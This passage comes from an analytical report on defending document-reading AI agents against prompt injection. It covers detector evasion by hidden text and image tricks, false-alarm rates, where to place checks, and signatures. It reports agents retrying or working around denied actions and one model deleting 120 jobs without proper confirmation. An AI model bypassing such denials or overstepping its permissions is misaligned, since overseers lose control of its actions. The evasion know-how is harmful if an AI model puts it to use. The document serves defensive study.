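| Adversarial perturbation | Noise or frequency statistics | Probably, with access to the model or a good stand-in | Strong for open models, less certain for closed ones |
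| Image that changes when resized | Peaks in the spectrum | Yes | Strong |
| Image that changes when resized | Difference between large and small versions | Not if the whole picture changes, but perhaps if a small area does | Weak for whole pictures |
| Readable instruction | Traces of editing | Yes, because an unedited picture can contain the words | Strong |
| Readable instruction | Typical wording | Often | Strong |
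| Readable instruction | Conflict with the user's task | No, but the attacker may mislead the judge | Uncertain |
| Hidden text | Stored phrases or unusual file structure | Often | Strong |
| Hidden text | Mismatch between page and extracted text | No, if the comparison covers all the text | Weak |

The entry for perturbations relies heavily on attacks against image classifiers and synthetic-image detectors. Steering an agent towards a particular action is harder than making a classifier answer wrongly, and having to evade detection could make it harder still. I am therefore less confident in the prediction for a closed agent than for the networks in those experiments, but I still wouldn't rely on noise statistics as the main defence.

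Even when counter-forensics research gives little reason to expect attackers to evade a detector, the operator may still be vulnerable. A traditional forger needs a particular picture to pass as authentic, but someone attacking an agent can often switch to a different kind of input. For example, if an operator compares every page with its extracted text, the attacker can print the instruction in ordinary type on page 14 of a long report.

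## Error rates, cost and proof of origin in use

Almost every document an agent receives is harmless, so even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. The operator has to decide who checks the alarms, how long a document can wait, and what the agent may do in the meantime.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose an agent receives 100,000 documents, and 100 of them contain a hidden instruction. The hybrid detector in *CrackedPDFs* caught 971 of 973 attacks and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. At the same rates, the 100,000 documents would produce

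*real alarms* = 100 × 971 / 973 ≈ 100

*false alarms* = 99,900 × 78 / 1,946 ≈ 4,004

Only about 2% of the alarms would be real, although the detector misses almost nothing. The general formula is

*precision* = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

where *p* is the share of documents that are attacks, *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the false positive rate. In this example, the false positive rate (4%) is 40 times the share of attacks (0.1%), which is why there are about 40 false alarms for each real one.

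Murray's PhantomLint flagged 3 of 3,257 conference papers, all by mistake, and detected all 113 real documents with hidden prompts. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 documents contained hidden prompts, it would raise 100 real alarms and 92 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be real.

The figure of 100 attacks is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Attacks among 100,000 documents | Hybrid: false alarms | Hybrid: alarms that are real | PhantomLint: false alarms | PhantomLint: alarms that are real |
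|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,008 | 0.2% | 92 | 10% |
| 100 | 4,004 | 2% | 92 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 3,968 | 20% | 91 | 92% |

A recruiter's situation may be close to the last row, since even by the lower estimate about 1% of résumés contain hidden text. The situation of a company that receives invoices mostly from long-standing suppliers is probably closer to the first row.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector can then miss many more attacks. At VLMGuard's published rates, a threshold that gave 999 false alarms among 100,000 inputs would catch about 75 of 100 attacks, and one that gave 100 would catch only 33.

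### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that each rate holds for new documents. One test used synthetic single-page files and the other used conference papers, so neither resembles the documents in an ordinary inbox.

Even for similar papers, PhantomLint's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly produce as few as 19 false alarms in the example, in which case 84% of alarms would be real, or as many as 269, in which case 27% would be.

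Nearly all of the hybrid detector's false alarms were on matched counterparts, which made up half the harmless test files. If such files made up only 1% of an operator's harmless documents, and the detector never flagged the others, it would raise about 80 false alarms instead of 4,004. Of all its alarms, 55% would then be real, slightly more than for PhantomLint. The gap between the hybrid detector's 2% and PhantomLint's 52% may therefore reflect the test files more than the detectors.

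The detectors would probably catch a smaller share of new attacks than they did in these tests, since both tests favoured wording or attack types that the detectors already covered. Attackers who adapt would lower both true positive rates further.

Alarms also tend to come in groups. If all 100 attacks are copies of one file from a mass mailing, the detector will probably catch all of them or none. If a supplier's invoice template triggers a false alarm, it will trigger one every month, but the operator may need to investigate only the first.

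Operators can measure the false positive rate on their own archive. If a detector raises no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless documents, its rate on similar documents is probably below 0.1%. If it raises none on only 100 documents, operators can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%, which would still allow almost 3,000 false alarms in the example.

### Running time and review

PhantomLint took 68.25 seconds per conference paper, so one laptop would need about 79 days to process 100,000 papers. Splitting the work across 79 laptops would cut the total to about a day, but each paper would still take over a minute.

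Shorter documents save less time than one might expect. The real documents with prompts, mostly CVs of one or two pages, took an average of 43.75 seconds each, or about 51 days for 100,000. One likely reason is that nearly all of them contained text that triggered OCR, while most of the conference papers probably contained little or none.

A faster first check would save most of this time. The structural scanner by Liu and Ming took less than 0.3 seconds per paper, or about eight hours for the whole batch. If the first check flagged 4,104 documents, as the hybrid detector would in the example, PhantomLint could examine those in a little over three days. But this arrangement catches only the attacks that both checks detect.

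Human review costs more than computing on a laptop. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, the hybrid detector's alarms would take 342 hours to review and PhantomLint's would take 16.

### Where to put a check

An operator can check the file as it arrives, the version the model receives, or the action the agent is about to take.

An operator can look for camera noise, earlier versions of a PDF, metadata or a digital signature only in the file as it arrived. Comparing an image at different sizes, or a page with its hidden text, also requires that file. If an email gateway converts attachments to plain text first, the operator can't run any of these checks.

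After resizing and text extraction, a check can examine the same pixels and characters that the model receives. OCR and detectors of adversarial perturbations belong at this stage, because a trace in the original may not survive resizing. This is also the first stage at which a screenshot can be checked, because the agent's own software creates it.

A check before a risky action doesn't need to recognize the attack. If the user asked only for a summary and the agent is about to change a supplier's bank details, it doesn't matter whether the instruction came from a deceptive font or a sentence in plain type. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has such a check, called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model evaluates certain commands that would run outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and blocks those it considers unsafe.

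But an attack doesn't always lead to a risky action. A hidden sentence that causes an agent to rank one applicant first may change only the ranking the user asked for, so a recruiter still has a reason to check the files.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how data moves rather than individual files. A browser agent may have tools that read web pages, local files and the user's history, and that send requests to other sites. Each tool moves data between areas that deserve different levels of trust. Since a model can't reliably distinguish data from instructions, it makes sense to restrict these movements even when no detector has raised an alarm. An agent that reads a stranger's PDF without access to email can't forward anything by email, whatever the PDF contains.

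### What an alarm should trigger

The right response depends on how many alarms are false and how much harm the agent could do.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What can still go wrong in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block the file | A harmless document is delayed or lost | The agent may look for another way to get it |
| Clean the file | Some accessibility text or image detail is lost | Visible instructions remain |
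| Ask the user | An interruption | The user may approve without looking closely |
| Limit the agent's permissions | Some tasks wait for a person | The agent's answer may still be misleading |

Blocking flagged documents is reasonable when half of them are attacks, but with the hybrid detector's figures it would delay 40 harmless documents for each attack it stopped.

Asking the user for approval has a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and over time they stop paying close attention. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't show carelessness. But someone who has dismissed 40 false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real. Anthropic's auto mode uses classifiers to reduce the number of requests.

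The operator also can't rely on the agent to stop when an action is denied. OpenAI tested what its models did after Auto-review denied an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the barrier was a warning or an access error instead, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

In a behavioural audit described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model was reminded that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn. It treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the block or wait for the approval.

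Instructions to ask before acting still help some models. OpenAI gave its agents a policy that listed when they needed the user's approval, and tested them on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests measured the agents' own mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks.

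Limiting the agent's permissions seems the best default when a detector raises many false alarms. The agent can still summarize a flagged invoice, but a person has to approve any payment. Removing hidden text also works well, because the agent can usually do its job with the visible content.

### What a valid signature establishes

The detectors above look for signs that something is wrong with a file. A digital signature instead lets the sender prove where the file came from.

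To sign a PDF, software calculates a hash, a short value that in practice changes whenever the file does. It then uses the signer's private key to create a signature from the hash, and stores the signature in the file with a certificate that links the key to a person or organization. The recipient's software recalculates the hash, then checks that the signature is valid using the matching public key and that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

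If a fraudster changes the account number on a signed invoice, the file's hash no longer matches the signed hash. Comparing the two reveals the change even if the edit leaves no visible trace and no detector was trained on anything like it.

A PDF signature covers a stated range of bytes, and someone can append a new version of the document after that range. The original signature can remain valid for the part it covers while the viewer displays something else. An operator's software therefore has to check whether the signature covers the whole file and, if not, what was added later. Some additions are legitimate, such as a second signature or a completed form.

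For images, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its Content Credentials store a signed record, called a manifest, that can list who created the image, which tools they used and what edits they made. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, sorts manifests into several groups:

- **Valid.** The signature is correct, the issuer is on IPTC's list of trusted issuers, and the image hasn't changed since signing.
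- **Modified.** The signature is correct but the image has changed, typically because a website recompressed it.
- **Expired.** The signing certificate has run out, so IPTC can't verify the claim.
- **Untrusted issuer.** The manifest is intact but the issuer isn't on the list, which can happen with legitimate companies such as Adobe or Canva.

A failed check is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and two operators with different lists of trusted issuers can get different results for the same picture.

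A valid credential proves only that someone with the signing key signed the file. It doesn't prove that the content is true, that the signer has good intentions, or that the file contains no instructions for an agent. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a poster showing an attacker's instructions, and an image generator that signs its output could produce a validly signed picture of the same words. An applicant can sign a CV that contains hidden instructions in white text, and the signature will protect that text from tampering too.

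*Content Credentials* (US Department of Defense, 2025) discusses the standard as a response to manipulated media that affect what people see and believe, which is a different purpose from protecting agents. To judge such media, it helps to know that a news agency took a picture and which edits it made. An agent's operator also has to know whether the sender has any authority over the agent. A supplier may state the amount on its invoice, but a valid signature on it doesn't entitle the supplier to tell the customer's agent to forward emails.

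Signatures are most useful when the operator already knows who should be sending documents. A company could ask its 50 regular suppliers to sign their invoices and keep a record of their certificates. It could then send any unsigned or altered invoice to a person for review. This would stop a stranger who imitates a supplier, but not someone who has taken over the supplier's signing system.

### How common credentials are

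Few images carry credentials. In mid-2026, IPTC found a manifest in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), and 13 of those manifests were valid. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website.

The share rose from 0.09% in May to 0.22% in the second half of June, but the counts, 4 images and then 15, are too small to show much about the trend. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) had reported a year earlier that practically no photographs published online carried the data. It blamed the standard's supporters for focusing on labelling AI images instead of adding credentials to all new photographs.

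Supporters of the standard are more optimistic. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points to a growing list of conforming products and describes a shift from supporting credentials to relying on them. C2PA released version 2.3 in February 2026, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. More products and members could lead to wider use, but IPTC's count suggests that wider use hadn't yet reached the websites it sampled.

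With credentials on 0.22% of images, an operator who rejected images without them would reject 99,780 of every 100,000. A missing credential is no reason for suspicion, and an attacker can send an unsigned image. Screenshots lose credentials because they copy an image's pixels but not its manifest. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) also discusses watermarks, which may survive a screenshot because they are part of the image, but a watermark wouldn't show whether the image is safe for an agent either.

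Comparable figures are hard to find for signed PDFs, which are probably more common among contracts and official documents than among everyday invoices, so an operator would have to count them in its own archive.

### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic describe several layers of defence for their agents, but give more detail about the models than about file checks. In December 2025, two months after launching its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

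In a post about browser agents, Anthropic warns that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry malicious instructions. Its classifiers scan the untrusted content that reaches the model for attacks such as commands in hidden text and manipulated images. This is probably the closest either company comes to describing image forensics, but the post doesn't explain how the classifiers examine an image. Anthropic tested the model without safeguards, with the original safeguards and with improved ones, against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques.

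OpenAI emphasizes training its models to resist attacks. It built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained GPT-5.6 to resist the attacks GPT-Red generated. OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra and also monitors all of that model's tool use for misaligned behaviour.

Neither company appears to have named tampering forensics, steganalysis or PDF structure analysis as a defence for its agents. They may use such methods without saying so, since a detailed description would help attackers.

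The table gives some of the injection rates from their system cards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, a technology news site, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder, an AI news site. The first figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the rest are from the card for GPT-6 Astra.

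| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
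| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection test, average | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The newer models are clearly better on each test, but comparisons between the two companies are less reliable because they may have used different versions of the Gray Swan test. The 0% result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, even for similar scenarios.

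None of these rates separates instructions in images from instructions in text. The graphical interface test comes closest, because the agent works from what is on the screen. Opus 4.6 did far worse there than in a restricted coding environment, where all 200 attack attempts failed. But the tasks and tools also differed, so the images may not be the reason.

Attack success rates also affect how useful a document scanner is. If 100 attacks reached GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% succeeded, about four would do harm. The hybrid detector would stop nearly all of those, but it would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for each attack that would otherwise have succeeded. PhantomLint would raise about 24. At the 0.21% attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra, these figures rise to about 19,000 for the hybrid detector and 440 for PhantomLint.

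This estimate assumes that the scanner is as likely to catch attacks that would fool the model as attacks that wouldn't. The Gray Swan results also suggest that attackers who can try repeatedly will succeed more often. 440 false alarms per prevented attack is probably too many for an agent that only summarizes newsletters. Checking that many alarms at five minutes each would take about 37 hours, but for an agent that pays invoices, that labor could still cost less than one large payment to the wrong account.
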